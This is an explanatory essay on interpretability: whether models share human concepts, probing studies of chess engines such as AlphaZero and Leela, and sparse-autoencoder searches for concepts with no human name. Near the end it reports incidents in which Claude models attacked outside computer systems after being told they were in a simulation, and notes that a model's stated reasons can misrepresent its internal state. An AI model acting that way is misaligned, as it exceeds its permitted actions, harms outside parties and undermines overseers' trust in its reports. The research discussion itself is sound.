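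Even this local agreement depends on how fine the comparison is. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares similarity measures, reports that *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that agreement between vision and language models fell sharply on larger sets of inputs when the number of neighbours stayed fixed. Agreement remained stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. The ten nearest neighbours of a picture are much more alike in a set of a million than in a set of a thousand, so the models seem to agree more on broad groupings than on fine distinctions, and an unnamed concept could easily be a fine distinction.

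### Agreement between models and human understanding

Even if future models agreed perfectly, people might not understand what the models agreed on. Pierucci and colleagues point out that independently trained systems could converge on the same distinction even if it had no adequate human description. Finding the distinction in a second model would then be good evidence that it was useful, but no evidence that anyone could learn it.

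Some of the comparisons include people. Huh and colleagues measured how often colours occur together in images and in text, and both resulting arrangements resembled the way people perceive colour. This is direct evidence of a shared structure, but only for colour, for which people already have concepts. They also cite similarities between networks and brain activity, but these are weaker evidence that people could understand a network's concepts, because people cannot describe most of what their own brains do when they recognise a face.

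The similarity scores could also miss a strange concept because they average over ordinary inputs. A distinction that matters for one caption in 10,000 would probably not come up among 1,024 captions. Two models could score highly while differing on the rare cases that worry safety researchers.

Even when activations agree, similarity scores do not show what the activations represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to horses and to cows seen in the dark, it might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Two models that respond in the same way get the same similarity score under either interpretation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what models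 are converging to, and that similarity depends on the data as well as the models.

Model stitching gives better evidence, because it tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned mapping, then check whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that stitching preserved planning performance across several pairs of good world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change, though with limits that depended on the networks' architecture. Researchers can't run the same test between a network and a person, because people have no comparable way to plug a network's activations into their own reasoning.

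Much of the agreement also has a simpler explanation. Current language and vision models learn from sentences that people wrote and pictures that people chose to take, so their training data already reflects human categories. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. This is reassuring for someone assessing a chatbot, because a model that predicts human writing has to track many human concepts. It is less reassuring for someone assessing a model that learns from other data. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of an electronic nose, which records how an array of gas sensors responds to a chemical over time. A network trained on those recordings may find useful distinctions that don't correspond to any smell that people perceive.

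Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. A specialised system, such as one that predicts protein structures, may find shortcuts that help only with its own task. Researchers therefore have more reason to expect a general model trained on human material to share human concepts than a narrow model trained on instrument readings.

### Olah's curve

Models might become more human-like as they improve only up to a point. Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, drew a curve of how easy models are to understand as they become stronger. On his curve, the simplest models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they cannot express the right concepts and rely on confusing mixtures of rules of thumb. As models approach human ability, they form clearer concepts and become easier to understand again. Beyond human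 ability, their concepts become increasingly unfamiliar, which makes them harder to understand.

The evidence for the first dip and recovery comes from image classifiers. In the online discussion *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah says that a network that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer, but very hard if it has a single one. AlexNet, a much larger image classifier from 2012, has quite a few neurons that people can interpret, and the later InceptionV1 seems clearer still. Olah stresses that these observations are informal. He drew the curve for a talk in about 2017 and meant it as a vague intuition.

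Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the dip exists in language models. He observes in the same discussion that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The curve has no scale for model strength, so a defender can place any model on it according to how easy the model is to read. They could reply to Nanda that small transformers are on the first easy part of the curve and today's large models are still in the dip, but this reply makes no prediction that could fail.

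A dip also might not involve the models' concepts. Olah suggests that weaker image models may be harder to read because they have memorised details of a small training set, or because they make more use of superposition, which he thinks is the main influence in language models. If superposition is the cause, a better method of separating the overlapping directions would make the same model easier to read without changing its concepts. Another participant suggests that the vertical axis should show how much of a model's total ability people can explain. A tiny transformer might then score low even though people understand nearly all of it, because it can do so little.

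The final decline matters most for alien concepts, but none of these observations is evidence for or against it. They come from comparing image models with one another and small language models with larger ones, and they don't show whether a network is hard to interpret because its concepts are unfamiliar or because it is large or tangled. A system that outperforms people at a task plausibly uses some concepts they lack. People may or may not be able to learn those concepts, and the curve does not distinguish new concepts they could learn from alien ones they could not.

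### Counting possible concepts

Pierucci and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect concepts beyond human description. They treat a property of a network's internal state as the set of all states that have it. A tiny network whose activation has three entries, each either 0 or 1, has eight possible states, from 000 to 111. A property includes or excludes each state, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible properties. These include "the first entry is 1", but also arbitrary lists such as "the state is 001, 010, 011 or 110".

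A property of N states can be described by answering yes or no for each state, which takes N bits, so there are 2^N possible properties. Most have no description much shorter than that list of answers. Fewer than 2^(N−10) bit strings are shorter than N − 10 bits, so fewer than one property in 1,024 can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list. Twenty binary entries give 1,048,576 states, so a typical property takes about a million bits to describe.

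If there are infinitely many states, Pierucci and colleagues can draw a stronger conclusion. All finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, but Cantor's theorem shows that no such list can include every set of states. Some properties must therefore have no finite description.

The mathematics is correct, but no model uses most of these properties, as Pierucci and colleagues accept. A network is a finite description of everything it computes, so every property it computes has a finite description. For example, a model with a billion weights of 16 bits each fits in two gigabytes, and those weights, together with the model's design and the location of a variable, completely describe that variable. An activation of 4,096 numbers at the same precision has up to 2^65,536 states, and listing a typical property of those states would take up to 2^65,536 bits, which no computer could ever store.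 Every property the model computes therefore belongs to the tiny minority with descriptions that are short by comparison.

The infinite version fails for a similar reason. Programs are finite texts, so we can number them and all the properties they compute. A network could compute a property outside this numbering only if its weights had infinitely many digits, and nobody can build such a network.

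The remaining problem is length, which Pierucci and colleagues also recognise for networks with finite precision. A useful description has to be far shorter than two gigabytes of weights, and the counting argument doesn't show whether a given variable has one.

The length of a concept's description is also an imperfect guide to whether people can learn it. Most people can learn to recognise a new colleague in a few minutes, though none of them could describe the face precisely enough to pick it out from thousands of others. Conversely, a page of code can define a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input, but nobody could learn to predict its output from examples. Training is unlikely to produce a concept like the hash, because the network also has to learn from examples. However, the network may have learned its concepts from far more data than a person could read in a lifetime.

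### Whether people can learn anything that can be explained

That last difference would matter much less if Deutsch is right to compare people with universal computers. He holds that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that any other being can explain. On this view, differences in speed and memory can delay people's understanding of an explainable concept but not prevent it.

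The history of science gives the idea some support. People evolved to deal with objects of roughly their own size, yet physicists learned quantum mechanics. But this record consists of successes. A phenomenon that nobody has explained could be beyond human understanding, or people may just not have found the right idea yet.

Even if Deutsch is right, his principle sets no limit on how long understanding will take. A person reading one weight per second would need almost 32 years to read a billion-weight model once, and would still not know how the weights work together. A safety assessment has to finish before the developer releases the model, so a concept that would take people decades to master is inaccessible for that purpose even though it is not alien.

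The principle also applies only to things that have an explanation. Suppose a model predicts fraud by adding up 10,000 weak signals, such as the time of day and the number of digits in a reference code, each with its own small weight. People could understand every signal and weight, but there may be no further idea behind the total, only a long list of things that happened to correlate with fraud in the training data. Deutsch's argument gives no reason to expect a shorter account in such a case. Researchers have to examine the model to find out whether a particular variable is like this or has a compact explanation that people could learn in a reasonable time.

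## Testing a model for concepts people already have

The simplest thing to look for in a model is a concept people already have. Chess is a good test case because players have spent centuries naming what matters in a position, computers can calculate many of these concepts, and the best engines play better than any person. Language models may share human concepts only because they learned from human writing, but some chess engines learned by playing against themselves, without any human games.

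### Building the test

The researcher begins by writing the concept as a function of the input. A player has the bishop pair, for example, when they own one bishop on the light squares and one on the dark squares, so for a position x

c(x) = 1 if the player to move has both bishops, and 0 otherwise

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines more than a hundred chess concepts in this way. Some, such as mobility, take a range of values. Mobility measures how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other side's, and whoever writes the function has to decide how much a knight's freedom counts relative to a queen's. A network that weighs them differently may do badly on the test even though it tracks mobility.

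The researcher then needs examples. If a concept is present in only 5 per cent of positions, a probe that always answers "no" will be right 95 per cent of the time. McGrath and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of positions with and without each yes-or-no concept, removed duplicates, and kept some positions back for testing. They trained a separate probe on each layer. Each probe computes w · h + b, a weighted sum of the entries in the activation h, and a penalty during training pushes most of the weights to zero. For yes-or-no concepts they report

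score = 2 × accuracy − 1

so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 1. For the other concepts they report r², the share of the variation in the concept that the probe predicts.

A probe can beat chance by learning the task itself, whatever the network represents. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. A probe can do this only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more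 accurate, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

Selectivity can also change which layer appears to represent a concept best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word present, which helps a probe memorise.

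However, selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw input is therefore a useful check. If a probe can read a concept equally well from the board itself, its success at layer 5 is little evidence of what the first five layers have done.

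### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an expected result, which a search procedure then uses to look ahead. The network has 20 layers, each with an activation of 16,384 numbers. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search, testing copies saved at different points in a million-step training run.

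The researchers took some of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written separate functions to evaluate mobility, king safety, threats and other features of a position. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as pins, forks and pawn patterns. They took positions from human games and used up to 100,000 to train each probe. As controls, they also trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers.

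Probes recovered many of the concepts, including complicated ones. From 64,000 training steps onwards, a linear probe on the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, more accurately in each successive part of the network. Accuracy for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, roughly when AlphaZero began to favour standard opening moves. A second training run gave similar results.

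Probes did poorly on some concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on weights partly caused this, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and a probe needs many weights to track them.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where a probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's evaluation. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such a capture because Stockfish's search will follow the exchange to the end, whereas AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through. The network seems to track something close to Stockfish's evaluation that also takes account of captures about to happen, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

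These results are good evidence that a network can arrive at human concepts without human data. They show how much of H, the set of concepts people have, is present in the network, but explanatory optimism is about how much of M, the set of concepts the model has, people can understand. A study that tests only for named concepts cannot find the model's other concepts. Later researchers extracted some of these from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

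### Checking that the network uses the concept

McGrath and colleagues measured correlation only, and they warn that a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept. The usual remedy is to delete the direction that the probe found and see whether the network does worse:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this often fails to remove the concept. Suppose that an activation has two entries and both contain the same value y, so that h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first entry, deleting its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The network's performance may collapse or stay the same, depending on which entry its later layers read, but in neither case has the researcher tested what happens without y.

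In small networks that tracked the nesting of brackets, Jiang found that deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by almost a third, yet a new probe could still read the nesting depth as well as before. Jiang therefore recommends fitting a probe, deleting its direction and repeating until no linear probe beats chance, then comparing the damage with that from deleting equally many random directions. In two larger pretrained models, deleting all the directions found this way reduced accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent in relative terms, while deleting random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent. Probes also worked best several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage, so a graph of probe accuracy by layer doesn't show where a network uses a concept.

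Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts shapes and found that how well a probe could read the count from activations did not show whether those activations affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, a probe could barely read the total count from the activations for one shape. Yet when they copied those activations from an image with two shapes into the run for an image with one, the model's answer changed from one to two. In the final layers, probes read the count from the activations for one shape with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying them did not change the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that probes for distinguishing truthful from deceptive answers gave heavy weight to many features that had little causal role.

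The best interventions test a specific prediction. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. In one position, White could give checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen, but only because Black's rook did not defend the pawn. The researchers had found a feature that is active on squares an enemy rook defends. When they copied its activation onto the pawn's square, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8 to 9.3 per cent, as it should if the network uses the feature to represent "defended by a rook". However, this result comes from a single position.

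### A chess transformer that "thinks like aliens"

AlphaZero's network contains many human concepts, but they might still disappear in its deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, argue that this happens in a different network, a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested six concepts:

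- open files and diagonals
- knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge
- pawn advances on the king's side
- pawn advances on the queen's side
- control of the centre
- pawn play in the centre

Their standard positions came from an existing suite of 1,500 that experts had labelled. They also collected 240 positions, 40 for each concept, from games of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places and so makes memorised openings useless. They used these to test whether the network had learned the concepts themselves or only familiar arrangements of pieces. They trained three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15.

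In early layers, the best type of probe reached about 80 to 85 per cent accuracy on the clearer concepts in standard chess. By layer 15, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, where 50 is chance. Accuracy fell most for pawn play in the centre. When Lomasov and colleagues trained the probe on standard positions and tested it on Chess960, its accuracy fell from 75 per cent at layer 2 to below 50 per cent at layer 15. They conclude that the network drifts away from human concepts as it gets closer to choosing a move.

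The sharpest fall in probe accuracy, on Chess960, is weaker evidence than it seems. The probe may have learned a direction that works only for standard positions, and a probe trained on Chess960 might still find the concept. The network also plays Chess960 far worse, at close to amateur level. The test is also small. If it used 40 positions with the concept and 40 without, random guessing would score between 39 and 61 per cent in 19 trials out of 20.

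This doesn't account for the whole pattern, because accuracy also fell with depth when Lomasov and colleagues trained and tested on standard chess. There are at least three ordinary explanations for that decline:

- **The concept may have changed form.** Their two linear probes read only the token that the network uses to score a move. The concept could remain in that token in a nonlinear form, or in the tokens that describe the board.
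- **The network may have finished with it.** An early layer could use a knight outpost to work out how good a move is. By layer 15, the move token has to carry the result of that assessment and has less need for the outpost. McGrath and colleagues saw similar late declines for threats and material in AlphaZero, and offered both this explanation and nonlinear encoding.
- **The probes may have been poorly trained.** The third probe read every token through a small neural network, but usually did worse than the others. For knight outposts in standard chess, it scored 62 per cent, while logistic regression on the move token scored 80. In principle the small network could have copied the logistic probe by ignoring every other token. Its lower score must therefore come from how it was trained, for example from too few examples, and not from missing information.

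Lomasov and colleagues report no control task, no test on the raw board and no intervention, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Without a test on the raw board, they also cannot rule out that a probe does well at layer 2 because the activations there still closely resemble the board. In that case, its success would not be evidence that the network thinks about chess as people do.

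### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The natural first step would be to get better training data. A programmer could write a rule for knight outposts and use it to label 100,000 positions automatically, as McGrath and colleagues did for their concepts. If accuracy at layer 15 rose to match layer 2, the original probes had too few examples. It would also help to train the same kind of probe to predict something that layer 15 almost certainly contains, such as the network's own estimate of who is winning. If the probe could not learn that, its failure on outposts would be weak evidence about what layer 15 contains.

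If accuracy stayed low, the next step would be to try a more flexible probe that reads all the tokens. Hewitt and Liang found that keeping such probes small can make them more selective. With ten hidden units, theirs still identified 97.2 per cent of parts of speech, while accuracy on the control task dropped to 80.6 per cent. The same probe should also be run on the raw board, because a flexible enough probe could find the pieces in the activations and compute the outposts from them. If it did much better at layer 15 than on the raw board, the network would still have the concept in another form.

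Researchers could test whether the network uses the concept and then drops it by applying Jiang's full deletion at an early layer and again at layer 15, checking each time that new probes can no longer detect the concept. If only the early deletion changed the network's moves more than random deletions did, the network would have finished using the concept by layer 15. If the late deletion did, the network would still be using the concept there. If neither did, the network may never have used it, although Jiang's method removes only information that a linear probe can read.

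None of these results would show that the late layers contain alien concepts, since failing to find a knight outpost is evidence only about knight outposts. To show that, researchers would first need to find a variable in those layers that affects the model's moves and that known concepts do not explain. They would then need to show that people could not learn it, which is much harder.

### What late layers compute in Leela

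Other work on Leela suggests what late layers may be doing. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a 15-layer Leela network that earlier researchers had shown to look ahead, meaning it represents moves later in a sequence and uses them to choose the next one. They passed each layer's activations straight to the part of the network that selects moves, which turned every layer into a complete, though weaker, chess player. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 351 at the input to 1,117 at layer 11 and 2,268 at the output. Over half of the improvement came after layer 11, in the part of the network where Lomasov and colleagues would expect human concepts to be fading.

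Sandmann and colleagues then asked how far each layer's preferred moves would improve human concepts such as king safety. For a concept c, a position s and a layer ℓ, they calculated

preference = Σ over moves m of P(m at layer ℓ) · [c(s after m) − c(s)]

If a layer gives 60 per cent probability to a move that adds 20 points of king safety and 40 per cent to one that loses 10, its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. Late layers increasingly favoured safe ones, sometimes over a winning sacrifice that a middle layer had already found.

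To test whether this shift was the cause, the researchers changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. On a separate set of 8,648 puzzles where the network had found and then lost the solution, the change recovered 71.7 per cent of the solutions. On a general set of puzzles, the network gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Random changes of the same size helped far less. Researchers can therefore use a familiar idea, excessive caution, to describe much of what goes wrong in the late layers and to work out how to correct it.

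This evidence is limited because the preference score describes only the moves that a layer favours, and a layer could favour safe moves without representing safety as such. Sandmann and colleagues also expect the network to have features that do not match Stockfish's concepts. But they did find that the square where the player's move after next would land strongly affected the output until about layer 11. The network then passed the information to the square where the player's next move would land. A probe on only the original square could have shown the information fading while the network was still using it elsewhere.

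Lin and colleagues found the same kind of concentration in their Leela network. By the last layer, almost all the influence on a move came from the squares where it starts and ends. They also found late features that can be described plainly, and checked them against rules. One feature in the last layer was active on the square where the network's preferred move would land. The rule held for 99.2 per cent of the feature's activations, and the feature was active in 78.7 per cent of the cases that the rule covered. Another last-layer feature was active when the network expected to lose, with corresponding figures of 83.1 and 77.7 per cent. Any chess player would understand both concepts, but neither is among the six that Lomasov and colleagues tested.

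Stronger play does not necessarily move computation away from tactics that people have named. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a skill level given as an input. Litman disabled its attention heads, the separate units within each attention module, one at a time. At a skill setting of 2,500, the heads that mattered for a knight fork, in which a knight attacks the king and queen together, were on average 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network than at 700. The shift was smaller for other moves. Maia-3 learned from human games, so this result is limited evidence about superhuman play, but the network did rely more on late layers for a tactic familiar to club players when set to play at a higher level.

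The Leela results make the ordinary explanations more likely, but they come from different networks, and nobody has yet run the experiments that would tell the explanations apart on the transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied. The late features that Lin and colleagues describe are also a selection of interpretable ones, so it is unclear how many others resist description. They mention some they could not interpret, and suggest causes ranging from errors in their decomposition to their own limited grasp of patterns that span the whole board.

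## Looking for concepts that have no human name

Most of the chess studies began with concepts that players had already named, so they showed little about what else a network contains. To find an unnamed concept, a researcher has to start from the network. Existing tools can do this, but they also produce directions that researchers can't interpret and that may not correspond to any concept the network uses.

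### What a labelled search cannot count

Suppose an auditor tests a model for 200 human concepts and finds 150. The auditor would get this result whether those 150 were nearly all of the model's concepts or one in a thousand, so the test can't show how many of the model's concepts are missing from the list.

A probe cannot find an unnamed concept, because nobody can label the examples needed to train it. A second auditor with a different list of labels would therefore miss the same unnamed concepts as the first, and comparing their results would not show how many they had both missed. Biologists can sometimes use a similar comparison to estimate how many fish they have missed. If they mark 100 fish, return them to a lake, and find that 20 of the next 100 they catch are marked, the lake probably holds about 500 fish. This estimate assumes that every fish has some chance of being caught.

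A labelled search can still reveal that something is missing. In the bank's fraud network, an auditor who tested for unusual amounts and new recipients would find both variables and could calculate that they explain only a third of the variance in the score. But the calculation would not show whether the rest came from one other variable or fifty, or whether people had names for them that the auditor had not tested for.

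Pierucci and colleagues ask why researchers keep finding familiar concepts if networks can represent so many others. They call this a "Fermi paradox", after the physicist who asked why nobody has seen aliens in so large a universe, and answer that researchers have mostly looked for familiar concepts. A method called Network Dissection, for example, compares the units of an image model with a fixed vocabulary of objects, parts, textures, materials and colours. This focus on the familiar explains the published results, but it isn't evidence that unfamiliar concepts are common, because such methods would have produced much the same results if every concept in the models had been familiar.

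Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but the bias can persist because researchers commonly judge the directions an autoencoder learns by how easy they are to describe. A direction's score is how accurately a language model can predict, from the description alone, whether the direction will be active on other texts. A direction that perfectly matched an unnamed concept would probably score badly, because no short description would fit. Researchers who keep only high-scoring directions would discard it. Those who keep every direction may still choose the autoencoder design with the best average score, and so favour designs that miss such concepts.

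High interpretability scores are also weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions a model uses, whether researchers are looking for familiar concepts or unfamiliar ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with ones in which either the directions or their patterns of activity were constrained to random values. The constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and did about as well when used to edit a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which autoencoders produced plausible descriptions for transformers that had never been trained.

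### A search that starts from the model

Pierucci and colleagues outline a search in which describing the concept comes last. They say the outline is not a complete discovery algorithm.

Researchers begin by looking for a structure that recurs in the model's activations across a defined set of contexts, such as a direction, a curve or a pattern spread over several layers. The structure is a candidate only if it also has a consistent role in the model's later computation. For example, there is a point halfway between a model's activations for "love" and for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but any two lists of numbers have a midpoint, so its existence alone doesn't make it a candidate.

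When an autoencoder yields a candidate direction v, the next step is to look for v again with new prompts, in other datasets, and with methods that make different assumptions. If v appears only in one autoencoder's dictionary, it may be a product of that autoencoder's training. This explanation becomes less likely if several independent methods recover v.

The researchers then test whether v affects what the model does. They add some amount δ of it to an activation,

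h′ = h + δv

and measure an outcome Y, such as how often the model refuses requests or uses a particular tool. They have to specify Y precisely, but Y itself doesn't need to be meaningful. One of the outcomes that Pierucci and colleagues suggest is whether the first and fifteenth words of the output both contain the letter "a". The researchers can also try removing v, though this requires deciding what its absence would look like. If v normally has a value near 5, setting it to 0 may put the model in a state that it never otherwise enters. A typical value from a comparable input could be a better reference.

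Almost any large change to an activation will affect the output, so the researchers repeat the test with changes of the same size in random directions. They also check that the text remains fluent. The choice of random directions matters because real activations may hardly vary along a direction drawn entirely at random, and comparison with such a direction can make an ordinary candidate look special. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a case where autoencoder errors seemed to disturb a language model's predictions more than random changes of the same size did. Two follow-up studies found that this difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another.

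The researchers must also allow for the number of candidates they have tried. If they test 32,768 directions on 20 outcomes, they make 655,360 comparisons. Even if only one comparison in 1,000 gave a false positive, they would have about 655 striking effects to report. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the candidate and the outcome on one set of data, fixing the procedure, and then repeating the test on another. They suggest weighing the result with a Bayes factor:

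BF = P(data | v has an effect of its own) / P(data | only context and general disturbance matter)

A value of 20 would mean that the data were 20 times more probable if v had an effect of its own than if it did not. The researchers have to specify both statistical models before looking at the new data.

The researchers try to say what v represents only after that. Several people could write descriptions independently, and the researchers could then test how well each description predicts v's activity on new texts. The case that v represents a concept with no human name is stronger if v and its effects stay the same while the descriptions disagree or predict poorly. Even without a good description, the researchers can record which other directions lie close to v and how its effects change with its size. Similarly, biologists can describe the rhythm and tempo of sperm whale calls, though much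 of the calls' function remains unknown.

Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed case of a model concept that has no human name. Their examples are all hypothetical, such as an "echoid" that makes distant tokens more likely to share a spelling feature. They say people could describe the echoid completely once they had found it. They also discuss real incidents in which Claude models attacked outside computer systems after being told that they were in a simulation. One model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. They use these incidents to show that a model's stated reasons can be an incomplete guide to its internal state, but caution that the incidents are not evidence of an unnamed concept.

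### What sparse autoencoders leave open

Sparse autoencoders are an obvious tool for the first step of this search, but they can produce directions that researchers can't interpret even if all the model's concepts are familiar. Barez and colleagues list feature splitting and instability between training runs among the known problems with sparse autoencoders, and either can have this effect.

Splitting and merging depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six directions, one for each colour and each shape, and would use two to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary could have nine, one for each combination, and would need only one for a blue square. Training rewards the autoencoder for using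 few directions at a time, so it may learn a direction for "blue square" even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary. It approximated each direction using about four simpler parts, and explained 55 per cent of the directions' variance. A direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. This combination has a familiar name, but if an autoencoder merged concepts that often occurred together and had no joint name, the direction might look unreadable even though people understood every part. Researchers should therefore try to break an unreadable direction into parts before treating it as an unnamed concept.

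A small dictionary can also leave out concepts. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 directions, and found that 657 directions in the larger one had no close match in the smaller. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding unmatched directions to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, so they carried information it had missed.

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a direction as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other dictionary. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their 32,768 directions. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, the dictionaries had about 131,000 directions and shared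 30 per cent. Many of the unshared directions were still interpretable, including one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

The results do not fit the assumption that each training run finds a random sample of the model's true features, which would let researchers estimate the total as biologists do with fish. If every direction had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight other runs (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). But when Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of directions appeared in just one of them.

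A larger experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues helps explain this. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most directions reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Disabling a set of stable directions harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than disabling four times as many unstable ones. They used more unstable directions because these are active less often. Most unstable directions also had mundane descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of these descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable directions.

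Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions differed between runs but lay in much the same region of the activations, as if two surveyors had mapped one field with differently angled grids. If a network used two readable variables, an autoencoder might return two directions that each mixed both variables, and neither direction would have a simple description. In that case researchers should study the whole region rather than assign a meaning to each direction. They can also pool the directions from several runs and keep those that recur. The dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues built this way reconstructed activations nearly as well as standard ones after brief further training.

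Two dictionaries that perform similarly may not contain the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are correct either. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance.

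Unnamed concepts might also lie outside the dictionary, in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues examined this remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models by fitting a linear map B that predicts it from the original activation:

h − ĥ ≈ Bh

Depending on the autoencoder, the map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the remainder's variance. Engels and colleagues think this linear part includes features that a larger dictionary could learn. The nonlinear part is the variance that neither the autoencoder nor the map explains. If an autoencoder explained 80 per cent of the variance in the activations and the map predicted half of the rest, the nonlinear part would be 10 per cent of the total variance.

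In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active directions was fixed. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will not remove the nonlinear part. Researchers also cannot dismiss it as harmless noise, because it affects the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part, descriptions of the directions from the nonlinear part were about 5 percentage points less accurate than those from the linear part.

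However, the nonlinear part may contain familiar concepts in a form that autoencoders handle badly. For example, Engels and others had found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle needs at least two directions, so it is hard to capture with a dictionary that treats each direction separately. The size of the remainder therefore limits how much of a model researchers can claim to have explained, but it doesn't show how many unnamed concepts the remainder contains. The remainder may still help them decide where to look, because larger dictionaries mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

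Finally, a direction may be readable and still have no apparent effect on the model. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) studied small transformers that generated text in artificial languages. In a language of arithmetic expressions, an autoencoder found a direction that was active exactly when the model needed one more expression to finish. The model still wrote the correct number of expressions every time, whether Menon and colleagues fixed this direction at its highest value, at zero or at the negative of its highest value. In a simplified form of English, changing a direction for adjectives had almost no effect on how many adjectives the model produced.

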